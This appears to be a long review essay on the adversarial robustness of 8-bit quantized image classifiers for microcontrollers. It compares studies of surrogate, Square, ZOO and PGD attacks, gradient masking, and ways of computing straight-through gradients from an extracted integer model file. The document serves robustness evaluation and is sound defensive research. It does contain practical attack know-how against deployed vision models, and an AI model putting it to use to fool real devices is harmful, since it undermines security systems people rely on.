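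The team say the attack ranks lower on the float model because it still acts as if the target were quantized, which makes its approach suboptimal. This is hard to accept, because nothing in the attack was fitted to quantization. The surrogate is a float network in both cases, FGSM and PGD are the ordinary versions, and the team describe the two-step method as well studied on full-precision networks. A simpler explanation is that a surrogate's decision boundary never quite matches the target's, and that this mismatch weakens the attack about as much on either version.

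The word "hardware" is also doubtful, because the experiment compares two number formats. To show a weakness in the hardware, the team would have had to run the same 8-bit network on different chips and find that the attack worked better on some.

### Borrowed figures and unequal budgets

The figures for ZOO and Square come from Costa and Pinto, who used the same architectures and datasets but trained their own networks. Before any attack, their CIFAR-10 models were more accurate than the models here, by 2.2 points at 8 bits and 3.5 points in floating point. This difference matters little because the surrogate attack outperforms the better form of Square by 27.6 points on the 8-bit model.

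The budgets are a bigger problem. Costa and Pinto ran the L∞ form of Square with a budget of 0.015, about half the surrogate attack's 8/255, or 0.031. *Breaking TinyML* lists the two as 0.01 and 0.03, a threefold gap, but 0.01 is the average change that Costa and Pinto measured in the finished pictures. The L2 form of Square is harder to compare. Its L2 budget was 1.0, while the surrogate attack could reach an L2 distance of 1.74 by changing all 3,072 values by eight grid steps. But Square could concentrate its changes in a few places and alter single values by far more than eight steps.

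The study therefore can't show that PGD on a surrogate is a better attack on 8-bit models than Square. At twice the budget (8/255), Square's patches would change the model's scores more, so the change would be more likely to register in the 8-bit model's coarsely stored scores. The model's accuracy might then fall a little or collapse, but the team did not run Square at that budget.

Unequal budgets may also make the surrogate attack look worse than it is. The Boundary attack and GeoDA lowered the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's 8-bit model to 6.5% and 13.0%, compared with 38.0% for PGD. But neither had a fixed budget, and the largest change to any value in a picture averaged 0.08, about 20 grid steps. Under the strictest threat model in *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, an attack succeeds only if it changes the label within limits on both the number of queries and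 the size of the change. Many of the Boundary and GeoDA pictures would presumably exceed a limit of eight grid steps.

Even with these reservations, the study shows that an attacker who has the right pictures and sees only labels can make an 8-bit CIFAR-10 model lose more than half of its correct answers, with changes of at most eight grid steps. Converting the model to integers gave no measurable protection against this attack.

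The remaining 38.0% is not a good estimate of the model's robust accuracy. The same attack left the float model at 40.2%, and undefended float classifiers usually do far worse than that under direct attack. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2020) ran PGD with the same budget directly on a larger float network for CIFAR-10, and its accuracy fell from 94.5% to 0.0%. The mismatch between surrogate and target therefore probably accounts for most of the 40.2%, and likely for most of the 8-bit model's 38.0% as well.

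### Better evidence that the attacks fail

Costa and Pinto's own results are stronger evidence for the team's main claim. They ran each attack directly on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, then on the float model, and tested the images from the float model on the 8-bit one. The target and attack settings are the same in both cases. The table gives the 8-bit model's accuracy.

| Attack | Run directly on the 8-bit model | Run on the float model, then tested on the 8-bit model |
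|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, L2 | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Square, L∞ | 82.3% | 29.9% |

An attack that can query its target should normally succeed more often than one developed on a different model and then transferred. In all three comparisons here, it succeeded less often. For the L∞ version of Square, the gap is 52.4 points. More than half of the test images therefore have an adversarial example, within essentially the same budget, that Square found using the float model but missed when it searched on the 8-bit model. Costa and Pinto attributed this to gradient masking, but still concluded that 8-bit models are generally more robust.

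Gupta and Ajanthan found the same pattern in networks with one-bit weights. Under direct PGD, one such network still classified 27.0% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, while its float counterpart got none right. Another, with one-bit weights and activations, got 78.0% right. Restarting the attack from 20 random points lowered these figures to 17.9% and 59.3%, so a more thorough search removed some of the apparent robustness. Adversarial pictures computed on the matching float networks fooled the one-bit networks more often than direct PGD did. Gupta and Ajanthan call the original result "fake robustness" because PGD succeeded almost every time once they rescaled the networks' scores, which improves the gradients without changing any classification.

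Coarse quantization doesn't always cause this failure, however. In *Defensive Quantization* (2019), Lin, Gan and Han trained two 2-bit networks to resist PGD, one with the tanh function, which flattens out for large inputs, and one with ReLU6, which cuts values off at 0 and 6. The tanh network withstood direct attacks better than adversarial images computed on a separate network, which suggests masking. The ReLU6 network showed no sign of masking and was slightly less robust than the full-precision network. A high robustness score on an integer model is therefore a reason to check the attack on that particular model.

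### What an equal-budget comparison would need

A fair version of the experiment would use one trained CIFAR-10 network, its 8-bit conversion, and the same correctly classified pictures for every attack. Square, ZOO's successors and PGD on the surrogate would all have an L∞ budget of 8/255. The Boundary attack and GeoDA look for small L2 changes, so a label-only attack designed for the L∞ norm would be a better comparison. In *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) say that random-search methods perform best in that setting.

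The attackers would also need equal access. In the existing comparison, Square has the model's scores and the surrogate attack has training pictures, but neither has both. Suya and colleagues corrected a similar imbalance. A published attack with four surrogate models had needed 1,242 queries per picture on average, against 2,317 for Square, which had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues let Square use the surrogates too, by first trying pictures computed on them and running Square only where those failed. This combination needed 117 queries and succeeded every time. A similar combination for the 8-bit model would begin with PGD on the surrogate, then run a label-only attack on the pictures for which PGD failed.

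They also advise running each attack until its success rate levels off, and comparing attacks by the total resources they use instead of at a fixed number of iterations. For a microcontroller, that total should include the queries and the time to train the surrogate. Two controls would show how much the queries help. One is a surrogate trained on public labels alone, and the other is an attack computed on the target's own float version.

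*AERIAL* (2026), a study of small networks that classify brain signals, uses much of this design. At a single budget of 0.005, a direct attack left the simulated 8-bit model with 22.6% accuracy, and an attack computed on the float model left it with 22.8%. The float model kept 22.8% under direct attack and 22.9% under an attack computed on the 8-bit model. These figures are for post-training quantization, and those for quantization-aware training are almost identical. If the direct attack on the 8-bit model had been failing, the attack from the float model should have reduced its accuracy clearly further.

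For the CIFAR-10 network, the most informative single run would be Square at 8/255 on the 8-bit model. If it brought accuracy below 38%, that would mean the surrogate attack had outperformed Square because of its larger perturbation budget. If accuracy stayed near 80% while PGD on the surrogate still lowered it to 38%, Square would clearly have missed adversarial examples that exist, and a manufacturer who had tested the doorbell with Square alone would have badly overestimated its robustness.

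## The cases for little change and for added fragility

If weak attacks explain most of the apparent robustness of 8-bit models, then conversion to 8 bits barely changes robustness, and a good attack should fool the float and integer models about equally often. The manufacturer could then take the float model's robust accuracy as a fair estimate for the doorbell. Other researchers argue that conversion adds weaknesses, because rounding can enlarge a disturbance as well as erase it. If they are right, that estimate is too high, which is more dangerous than an estimate that is too low.

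### Equal attacks on brain-signal classifiers

The clearest recent evidence for little change comes from *AERIAL*, which Saim Rehman and Muhammad Shafique published in September 2026. They used brain activity recorded from nine people with 22 scalp electrodes. They trained two kinds of small network, EEGNet and ShallowConvNet, to classify which of four movements a person was imagining, using three random seeds for each kind.

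They then made compressed versions, some with simulated 8-bit quantization and others pruned by setting the smallest weights to zero. They ran PGD directly on every version, with the same 20 steps and five random restarts. Because the quantization was simulated, PGD could follow approximate gradients on the 8-bit versions too. The table gives the results for an L∞ budget of 0.005.

| Network | Version | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
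|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | Float | 57.39% | 22.83% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, post-training | 57.42% | 22.57% |
| EEGNet | 8-bit, quantization-aware | 57.45% | 22.52% |
| EEGNet | 50% pruned | 58.38% | 23.60% |
| EEGNet | 70% pruned | 25.96% | 24.01% |
| ShallowConvNet | Float | 57.73% | 42.39% |
| ShallowConvNet | 8-bit, post-training | 57.60% | 42.08% |

Quantization changed robust accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points at most. Robust accuracy means little unless it is compared with ordinary accuracy. The 70% pruned network, for example, has the highest robust accuracy of the EEGNet versions only because its ordinary accuracy was already near chance (25% with four classes), so the attack could barely lower it.

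PGD seems to have been strong enough for these networks. In a pilot run, 10, 20 and 50 steps all gave the same average accuracy. Even FGSM, which takes a single step, was less than one point behind PGD on the float EEGNet at every budget. The networks therefore seem to respond almost linearly to such small changes, which makes them easy to attack with any gradient method. A network with a more curved loss might be harder for PGD to attack after rounding.

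### Transfer efficiency

Rehman and Shafique summarize how well attacks carry over between versions as transfer efficiency:

transfer efficiency = (A_clean − A_transfer) / (A_clean − A_direct)

A_clean is the target model's ordinary accuracy, A_transfer is its accuracy on adversarial signals computed on the other model, and A_direct is its accuracy under PGD run on the target itself. A value of 1 means that the transferred attack lowers accuracy as much as the direct one.

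Signals computed on the float EEGNet left the post-training 8-bit version with 22.78% accuracy, so the transfer efficiency is

(57.42 − 22.78) / (57.42 − 22.57) = 34.64 / 34.85 = 0.994

In the other direction, signals computed on the 8-bit version left the float model with 22.92%:

(57.39 − 22.92) / (57.39 − 22.83) = 34.47 / 34.56 = 0.997

For the 50% pruned network, the values were 0.963 from float to pruned and 0.928 from pruned to float. The pruned network's robust accuracy was close to the float model's, but transferred attacks lowered accuracy by about 1.3 and 2.5 points less than direct attacks did. Pruning also changed the network's gradients more than quantization did. Two compressed models can therefore have the same robust accuracy but differ in how well attacks transfer to them.

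Transfer efficiency approaches 1 as the attack budget grows, because both attacks leave few correct classifications to overturn. ShallowConvNet is a useful check on this effect because it still classified 42% of the signals correctly under attack. Its transfer efficiencies were 0.979 and 0.996 for 8-bit quantization, and 0.897 and 0.904 for pruning.

A ratio well above 1 can also be a sign that the direct attack is failing. For Costa and Pinto's L∞ Square attack on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, the ratio is (87.5 − 29.9) / (87.5 − 82.3), or about 11. None of the ratios for the 8-bit brain-signal networks exceeds 1.

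These results come from two small networks and one set of recordings, and none of the tests used images or a microcontroller. A check on real hardware used a Jetson Orin Nano, which is far more powerful than a microcontroller and ran some operations in floating point. The attack altered the signals after the software had standardized them, so its perturbation budget of 0.005 can't be compared with one for pixels.

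### Why 8-bit rounding might change so little

A simple calculation suggests that the result is not limited to brain signals. Each unit in a network adds up many weighted inputs. An attack sets the direction of every change so that all of them push the sum the same way, and the total effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Rounding errors are not coordinated this way, so they largely cancel.

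If a unit sums 1,000 inputs, all with weights of size w, an attack that moves each input by one grid step s shifts the sum by 1,000 × s × w. The rounding error in each input lies between −s/2 and s/2, with a standard deviation of s/√12, or about 0.29s. If the errors are independent, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of √1,000 × 0.29 × s × w, or about 9 × s × w. The attack's effect is therefore about 110 times as large as the rounding noise.

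Rounding can change the classification of an image that already lies very close to the decision boundary, but it can hardly undo the effect of a coordinated perturbation of that size. The calculation leaves out the rounding of weights, which introduces the same errors for every image. Kiselev's measurements on a digit-recognition network suggest that at 8 bits these errors move the boundary only slightly.

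With 3 bits, the same range of values has 7 steps instead of 255, so each step is about 36 times as large. The same attack would be only three times as large as the rounding noise. Results for very coarse networks are therefore a poor guide to 8-bit ones, which matters for the evidence that quantization adds weaknesses.

### How rounding can enlarge a disturbance

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han found that rounding inside networks with 1 to 5 bits made them more vulnerable to adversarial changes, and attributed this to error amplification. Reducing the number of colours in a picture, by contrast, can remove a small adversarial change.

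Suppose a layer's outputs run from 0 to 6 and are stored in 3 bits, so that neighbouring values are 0.857 apart. If an attack changes an output from 1.00 to 1.10, both round to 0.857 and the disturbance disappears. If it changes an output from 1.25 to 1.35, the first rounds to 0.857 and the second to 1.714, so the disturbance grows from 0.10 to 0.857.

To measure the balance of these two effects, Lin, Gan and Han compared the first layer's outputs for 128 CIFAR-10 images and their altered copies, with and without 3-bit rounding. Rounding brought the two sets of outputs closer together when the attack's budget was below about 3/255 and drove them further apart when it was larger.

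Later layers worsen the problem because each can stretch the difference it receives, and these effects multiply. Ten layers that each enlarge a difference by a factor of 1.3 enlarge it almost fourteenfold. A small change to the picture can therefore grow until rounding adds to it. Lin, Gan and Han's results support this explanation. When they trained networks with a penalty on stretching, the quantized versions lost their disadvantage. With the strongest penalty in their main comparison, every quantized version did slightly better than the full-precision one.

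Without the penalty, quantization appears to reduce robustness severely. Under an FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255, a large CIFAR-10 network kept 39.3% accuracy at full precision, 30.2% at 5 bits, 19.0% at 4 bits and 14.1% at 3 bits. A second network lost 25.3 points of accuracy under attack at 5 bits, though its ordinary accuracy barely changed.

However, the 39.3% reflects the weakness of FGSM more than the robustness of the full-precision network, since PGD with the same budget reduced that network's accuracy to 1%. Quantization therefore removed protection against a crude one-step attack from a network that already had almost none against a stronger attack.

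The study also did not test 8 bits, where rounding can widen the gap between two values much less. Rounding adds at most one step to the gap, which on a range from 0 to 6 is 0.857 at 3 bits and 0.024 at 8 bits. Many such errors could still add up over a deep network, but the 2019 results do not show that they do.

### Noise, blur and bad weather

Some of the newer evidence for fragility concerns natural corruptions, such as sensor noise, blur and poor contrast. Nobody chooses these faults to fool a particular model, so they test something other than adversarial robustness. The tests also require no search for an attack, so gradient masking can't distort the result. Quantization can improve one kind of robustness while reducing the other. *RobustMQ* (2023), a benchmark of quantized image classifiers, reports that these classifiers resisted attacks better than float models but coped worse with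 natural corruptions.

In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) converted the weights of several image classifiers to 4 bits and left the activations in floating point. They tested the models on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs artificially corrupted at several levels of severity. One of the models was DeiT-S, a transformer that takes up 84 MB before conversion, far too much for a microcontroller.

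Conversion lowered DeiT-S's accuracy on clean photographs by less than one point, from 79.85% to 78.94%. At the highest corruption severity, accuracy fell by 5.62 points on photographs with altered contrast, from 39.46% to 33.84%, and by 3.90 to 4.30 points for each of three kinds of noise. Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues picked out these four worst cases to show the problem. Average accuracy across the four fell from 34.0% in floating point to 29.5% with 4-bit weights and 12.1% with 3-bit weights. Accuracy on clean photographs was still 73.6% at 3 bits, so a test on clean photographs alone would have missed most of the damage.

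ResNet50, a convolutional network, lost only 0.15 points on the one corruption reported for it. This is weak evidence that convolutional networks are safer, because the conversion evidently left most of the convolutions unquantized. The file shrank only from 97.8 to 91.0 MB, whereas converting all the weights from 32 to 4 bits would have shrunk it to about an eighth of its size.

At 8 bits, the pattern is different. In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) tested 26 crowd-counting networks on four datasets with 23 corruptions. For each network and dataset, they measured the percentage by which corruption raised the counting error. Conversion to 8 bits reduced that percentage in 60 of the 104 comparisons and increased it in 44, a split that chance could easily produce.

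Individual networks did change, though, typically by 1.91 percentage points up or down, compared with 0.04 for conversion to 16-bit floating point. Hasan and Peng ran these accuracy tests on a data-centre processor and left some sensitive operations at higher precision, so a fully integer model could shift more. Even so, the results give no reason to expect 8-bit conversion to make a doorbell generally worse in fog or poor light, although the shifts in individual networks are a reason to test the converted model under those conditions.

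### Different answers to ordinary pictures

Two models can have almost the same accuracy and still fail on different inputs. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) compared three float image classifiers with 8-bit versions made by quantization-aware training. On 6.3% to 8.1% of ordinary pictures, one version was right and the other wrong. These figures leave out pictures that both versions got wrong in different ways, so the total disagreement was probably higher.

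ResNet50's accuracy fell by only two points, from 72.1% for the float model to 70.1% for the 8-bit model. The 8-bit model got 1,510 pictures wrong that the float model got right, but it also got 925 right that the float model got wrong, which offset most of the losses. Hao and colleagues also show that an attacker can find inputs on which only the deployed version fails.

They took their measure of disagreement from *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (Cidon, Pergament and colleagues, 2020), which studied the same model on different phones. In that study, 14% to 17% of pictures received different labels on at least one phone, and image compression and camera processing caused much of the variation. Quantization is thus one of several reasons a deployed model may disagree with the one on the workstation.

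Disagreement between the full-precision and quantized versions of a network matters more in a task with two classes, because one of the versions must then be wrong. In *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models*, Kotla and Gomez (2026) studied the classification of growths in mammograms as malignant or benign. They quantized four trained networks to 8 bits and compared the probabilities each network gave for the same image before and after quantization.

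The float and 8-bit versions of ResNet-50 gave strongly different probabilities in 123 of 1,152 predictions. A strong difference would be, for example, a 75% chance of malignancy from one version and 40% from the other. In these cases the float model was right 70.1% of the time and the 8-bit model 30.7%. ResNet-50 had also lost 6.5 points of overall accuracy, so it was not converted very well. VGG-16, which lost about two points, had only 56 such predictions.

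This is consistent with the finding that robust accuracy barely changes at 8 bits, because the decision boundary can shift slightly without changing the average distance from inputs to it. But the shift also means that a doorbell running the quantized model can miss a particular visitor whom the float model recognized, even if both models score equally well in an attack test.

### How the quantization pipeline changes the verdict

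The studies also disagree because they quantize differently. The 2023 review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* found some reports that plain quantization reduces robustness and others that it improves it. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2024) traced this contradiction to differences in which weights quantization starts from, whether any training follows, and whether that training includes adversarial examples.

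The experiments used one small network, ResNet20, on CIFAR-10. Some versions started from hardened weights, which come from training the network on adversarial images. The table gives accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255. The last column shows a float network given the same training steps without quantization.

| Starting weights | Conversion | 8-bit model | Float control |
|---|---|---|---|
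| Ordinary | Post-training | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Hardened | Post-training | 46.58% | 46.43% |
| Hardened | Quantization-aware training on clean pictures | 0.03% | 0.00% |
| Hardened | Quantization-aware training on adversarial pictures | 47.36% | 46.34% |
| Ordinary | Quantization-aware training on adversarial pictures | 36.89% | 41.25% |

Quantization-aware training on clean pictures reduced the hardened network's robust accuracy from 46.43% to 0.03%. The float control's robust accuracy also collapsed, so the extra training on clean pictures, rather than quantization, had erased the hardening. In most rows, the 8-bit model and its control differ by about one point or less, but in the last row the 8-bit model is 4.4 points behind.

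The effect of quantization also depends on the size of the attack. With a budget of 1/255, Li and colleagues found that rounding activations to 2 bits raised robust accuracy by 33.47 points, while at 8/255 networks without adversarial training had almost no protection at any bit width. Their figures for hardened networks show robustness rising slightly after post-training quantization, from 46.43% in floating point to 47.84% at 4 bits, although they write that it falls with fewer bits.

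In *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks*, Shrestha and Großmann reached the opposite conclusion to Lin, Gan and Han with the same attack, FGSM, and the same dataset, CIFAR-10. They tested a ResNet20 with a budget of 0.05, or nearly 13 grid steps. The table shows the result beside the average L2 change that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed.

| Precision | Accuracy under FGSM | L2 change, Carlini-Wagner |
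|---|---|---|
| Float | 11.9% | 0.111 |
| 16-bit | 36.7% | 0.112 |
| 12-bit | 30.8% | 0.102 |
| 8-bit | 29.9% | 0.155 |
| 4-bit | 29.2% | 0.249 |
| 1-bit | 13.7% | 0.822 |

Robust accuracy under FGSM was three times as high for the 16-bit network as for the float one, but 16 bits allow 65,536 different values, so the rounding is far too fine to have caused this. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded almost every time at every precision, and it needed to change the input by practically the same amount for both networks.

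The cause must lie elsewhere in the pipeline. Shrestha and Großmann trained a new network for each bit width instead of converting a finished float network. They used a method called DoReFa-Net, which passes the weights through a tanh function and clips activations to between 0 and 1. A clipped activation has a gradient of zero, so FGSM may have had less gradient information to use. Shrestha and Großmann attribute the FGSM result to gradient masking.

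Separate training also makes the 8-bit result hard to interpret. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed a 40% larger change on the 8-bit network than on the float network, but two networks trained separately can differ for reasons unrelated to their number format. Only training repeatedly at each bit width, or converting a single trained network, could separate the effect of the number format from the effect of separate training.

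A manufacturer who quantizes the doorbell's network after training can simply compare the 8-bit model with the float model it came from. Quantization-aware training changes the weights through further training, so robustness tests made on the earlier float model may no longer apply. The manufacturer would then need to repeat them on a float network given the same additional training.

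## Whether useful gradients can be computed for an integer model

PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack all need the model's gradient. Costa and Pinto argue that such attacks cannot work directly on models that follow TensorFlow Lite Micro's rules. *AERIAL* nevertheless ran PGD on simulated 8-bit models, using approximate gradients. If approximate gradients are good enough, a high robustness score under ZOO or Square is weak evidence of robustness, because a stronger test was available.

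### A staircase with one input

A model with one input x and one score is enough to show the problem. Suppose the float version computes a score of 2x, so that its slope is 2 everywhere. The integer version first rounds x to the nearest grid value:

score(x) = 2 × round(255x) / 255

The graph of this function is a staircase. The derivative is zero on the flat part of each step and undefined at the edge, where the score jumps. An attack that follows the exact gradient therefore never changes the input.

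An attacker can instead try to estimate the slope at x by taking the difference between the scores at x + h and x − h, where h is small, and dividing it by 2h. This finite difference depends heavily on x and h.

| x | h | Difference in score | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7134 | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7156 | 0.0001 | 0.0078 | 39.2 |
| 0.7134 | 0.003 | 0.0157 | 2.6 |
| 0.7134 | 5/255 | 0.0784 | 2.0 |

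With h = 0.0001, the two points lie on the same step for about 95% of values of x, and the estimate is zero. For the other 5%, the points lie on either side of a jump, and the estimate is about 20 times too large. These errors cancel if the attacker averages over many randomly shifted inputs. Without such shifts, pictures from an 8-bit camera are the worst case, because their pixel values lie in the middle of the flat steps.

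Larger values of h work better here, and the slope is exact when h is a whole number of grid steps. A real network also rounds its activations after each layer, so no single h suits every rounding operation.

### Where the zeros come from

Costa and Pinto used finite differences to estimate gradients for their CIFAR-10 network. On average, 70.2% of the values were zero at 32 bits, 72.7% at 16 bits and 88.2% at 8 bits. They conclude that quantization makes gradient masking more likely. The increase at 8 bits supports this, but the exact gradient of an integer model would be all zeros, so the 88.2% figure depends on the estimation method as much as on the model.

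The 70.2% is harder to explain. The float model has no rounding steps, and it would be strange if more than two thirds of the values in a photograph had no effect on its output. Something other than quantization probably causes many of these zeros.

One candidate comes from a study of voting machines. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (*Busting the Paper Ballot*, 2025) trained ordinary 32-bit networks to decide whether a bubble on a ballot was filled in, a task with two classes, like person detection. They ran PGD on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that the networks classified correctly. For one ResNet-20, the gradient at the first step was exactly zero on all 1,000 images, although the network had not been quantized or defended against attacks.

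The cause was the softmax, the final operation that turns a network's scores into probabilities. With the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the scores is p − y, where p holds the predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the correct class's score leads by more than about 100, the other classes' probabilities are too small for a 32-bit number. The computer rounds them to 0 and the correct class's probability to 1, so p − y is zero and so is the gradient for every pixel.

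Finite differences of the probabilities fail much sooner. At a lead of about 18, the correct class's probability already rounds to exactly 1 as a 32-bit number, so small changes to the picture don't change the stored value. The 8-bit model stores probabilities in steps of 1/256, so in a two-class task a lead of little more than 5 is enough to reach the highest value. If Costa and Pinto estimated their gradients from probabilities, this rounding could explain both the many zeros at 32 bits and much of the increase at 8 bits.

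The averages also don't show how the zeros are distributed across pictures. An average of 88.2% could mean that every picture has about 360 usable gradient values out of 3,072, or that about one picture in eight has a complete gradient and the rest have none. The second case is closer to what a saturated softmax would produce. Counting zeros separately for each picture would distinguish the two.

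### Passing gradients straight through the rounding

Costa and Pinto rule out white-box attacks because these models use different scales for the inputs, weights and outputs of a single layer. They reason that a gradient can be calculated only by converting everything to a common floating-point format first. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) reports that 8-bit palm-recognition networks gave no effective gradient for an attack that reconstructs a representative image of a person from a recognition model. The paper cites rounding and adds that native integer operations may lack code for computing derivatives.

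These obstacles rule out an exact gradient from the deployed program, but an attack can use an approximate one. The scales are constants in the model file, so they are easy to handle in a derivative. The main difficulty is rounding, which the straight-through estimator treats as the identity function when computing the gradient.

The attacker reads the weights, scales and zero points from the file and builds the same network in a floating-point framework such as PyTorch. Wherever the integer model rounds a value x, the copy computes

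x̂ = S × (clip(round(x/S) + Z, −128, 127) − Z)

The program rounds and clips numbers to values that the integer model can represent. To compute the gradient, it uses a derivative of 1 for each rounding step, except where a value was clipped, where it usually uses 0.

The example neuron from the opening section shows why this can succeed. Its first input had the integer value 182 and a weight of −0.43, its accumulator reached 5,097, and its output rounded to 8 grid steps. The exact derivative is zero, but the straight-through derivative is −0.43, so an attack designed to raise the output lowers the input. Lowering it by one grid step raises the accumulator to 5,140. Dividing by 600 gives 8.57, which rounds to 9, and the output rises from 0.188 to 0.212.

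The estimator predicted a rise of 0.0017, about a fourteenth of the actual rise of 0.024. But the sign was correct, and the L∞ forms of FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient value. One grid step in the other direction would have left the output at 8.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the straight-through estimator as a special case of a more general attack technique. The general technique runs the model normally on the forward pass and replaces any operation that has no useful derivative with a smooth approximation on the backward pass only. Each step is less accurate, so the attack often needs more iterations. When they used the approximation on the forward pass too, attacks on some defences became many times less effective or failed completely.

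This distinction weakens Costa and Pinto's objection that attacking a converted model only tests transferability. The objection is right for a model converted back to ordinary floating point, because its activations are no longer rounded. Simulated quantization keeps the rounding, so the attack checks each altered image against the rounded model and can adjust its next change. If the simulation reproduces the integer model's outputs, the attack amounts to a direct attack with an approximate gradient.

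The straight-through approximation gets worse as the quantization grid gets coarser. *StableQAT* (2026), a paper on training quantized networks, says that the mismatch between rounding and the straight-through derivative makes gradients biased and unstable, especially at very low bit widths. At 8 bits, evidence from attacks suggests that the gradients can still be useful.

Hao and colleagues describe how an attacker can extract the scales, zero points and weights from a downloaded model and recover a differentiable version without losing accuracy. They ran PGD on three 8-bit ImageNet classifiers with a budget of 8/255, 20 steps and a step size of one grid step. The attack succeeded on 98.7% of pictures for ResNet50 and MobileNet and 98.4% for DenseNet121. They had produced these networks with quantization-aware training, which already uses a differentiable version, so the result is better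 evidence that the gradients are useful than that the extraction works. A wrong answer is also easier to cause in these classifiers than in a two-class person detector, because many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are similar.

*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) tested the conversion itself on TensorFlow Lite models from mobile apps. The researchers used a tool to turn the models into PyTorch networks, then ran PGD and the basic iterative method on them. For apps with ImageNet models, the success rate was 89.03%, compared with 10.23% for attacks computed on similar networks that the researchers found online and fine-tuned. The perturbations were also a hundred times smaller. TensorFlow Lite files can hold float models too, so the result mainly shows that the file format doesn't prevent gradient attacks.

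An attacker who can't extract the model can still compute gradients on a surrogate, as *Breaking TinyML* did. A manufacturer has the model file and doesn't need a surrogate.

### Telling a masked model from a robust one

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing because of its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
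- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The same idea can be applied to attacks that don't use gradients by comparing a direct attack with a transferred one. The difference is clearest for the L∞ form of Square on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model, where accuracy is 82.3% under the direct attack and 29.9% under the transferred one. Costa and Pinto's other two networks follow the same pattern. The table gives the 8-bit models' accuracy.

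| Attack | Person detection, direct | Person detection, transferred | Coffee, direct | Coffee, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, L∞ | 86.0% | 67.7% | 78.7% | 59.9% |
| Square, L2 | 64.6% | 51.7% | 65.2% | 38.9% |
| ZOO | 84.0% | 64.0% | 97.0% | 92.0% |

In all six comparisons, the attack found more adversarial examples for the 8-bit model when it searched on the float model than when it searched on the 8-bit model itself. For person detection, 86.0% therefore overestimates robust accuracy, and 67.7% is only an upper limit.

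Comparing direct and transferred attacks can reveal that a direct attack is weak, but it can't confirm that one is strong. The Boundary attack worked much better on the 8-bit CIFAR-10 model when run directly, leaving 6.5% accuracy, than when transferred, leaving 69.7%. Yet AutoAttack's results on the same model showed that the Boundary attack's changes to the pictures were several times larger than necessary.

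The Boundary attack also shows why every test should include the float model. The attack has no fixed budget and should eventually fool any classifier, but it failed on the person detector at every precision. Accuracy stayed at 91.3% for the float model and 91.0% for the 8-bit model. Without the float result, the 8-bit model would have looked extraordinarily robust.

Passing all five of Athalye and colleagues' checks doesn't rule out masking either. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers have come to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had warned that it might not.

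### Masking in networks with one to four bits

Much of what researchers know about masking in quantized networks comes from extremely coarse ones. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) proposed in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* that robustness is another benefit of binary networks, whose weights and activations are mostly limited to −1 and +1. They attacked digit-recognition networks with FGSM, allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and repeated the attack through a surrogate model. The table shows the accuracy of their largest networks under attack.

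| Network | Direct FGSM | FGSM through a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Float | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary, with a learned scaling factor | 16% | 54% |

The plain binary network looks far more robust than the float one under the direct attack, but less robust under the surrogate attack. Adding a small learned scaling factor inside the network completely removed the apparent advantage under direct FGSM. Galloway and colleagues noted that in one of the plain binary networks, the scores before the softmax were about four times as large as in the others, which saturated the softmax and made the gradients vanish. They suspected that the discontinuous gradients of the rounding caused a second kind of gradient masking.

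They still saw a real advantage for binary networks against the Carlini-Wagner attack. After 1,000 iterations, a binary network kept 19% accuracy, while the float networks fell to 0%. A version of the binary network that redrew some of its weights at random on every run kept 38%. Athalye and colleagues count such randomness as another source of misleading gradients, and they correct for it by averaging the gradient over many random draws.

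In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradients being unusable, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. One of the broken defences replaced each pixel value with a discrete code, which resembles quantizing the input. Used alone, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.031.

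Bernhard and colleagues then separated the effect of rounding weights from that of rounding activations. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy after three attacks on fully quantized networks. The last column gives accuracy after ZOO on networks where only the weights are rounded.

| Precision | Carlini-Wagner | SPSA | ZOO | ZOO, only weights rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Float | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
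| 4-bit | 5% | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| 3-bit | 9% | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| 2-bit | 6% | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| 1-bit | 11% | 16% | 56% | 0% |

ZOO fails only on the networks with rounded activations, where its finite differences are either zero or far too large. The Carlini-Wagner attack has the same objective but uses straight-through gradients, and it succeeds almost everywhere. This is good evidence that ZOO fails because of how it estimates gradients.

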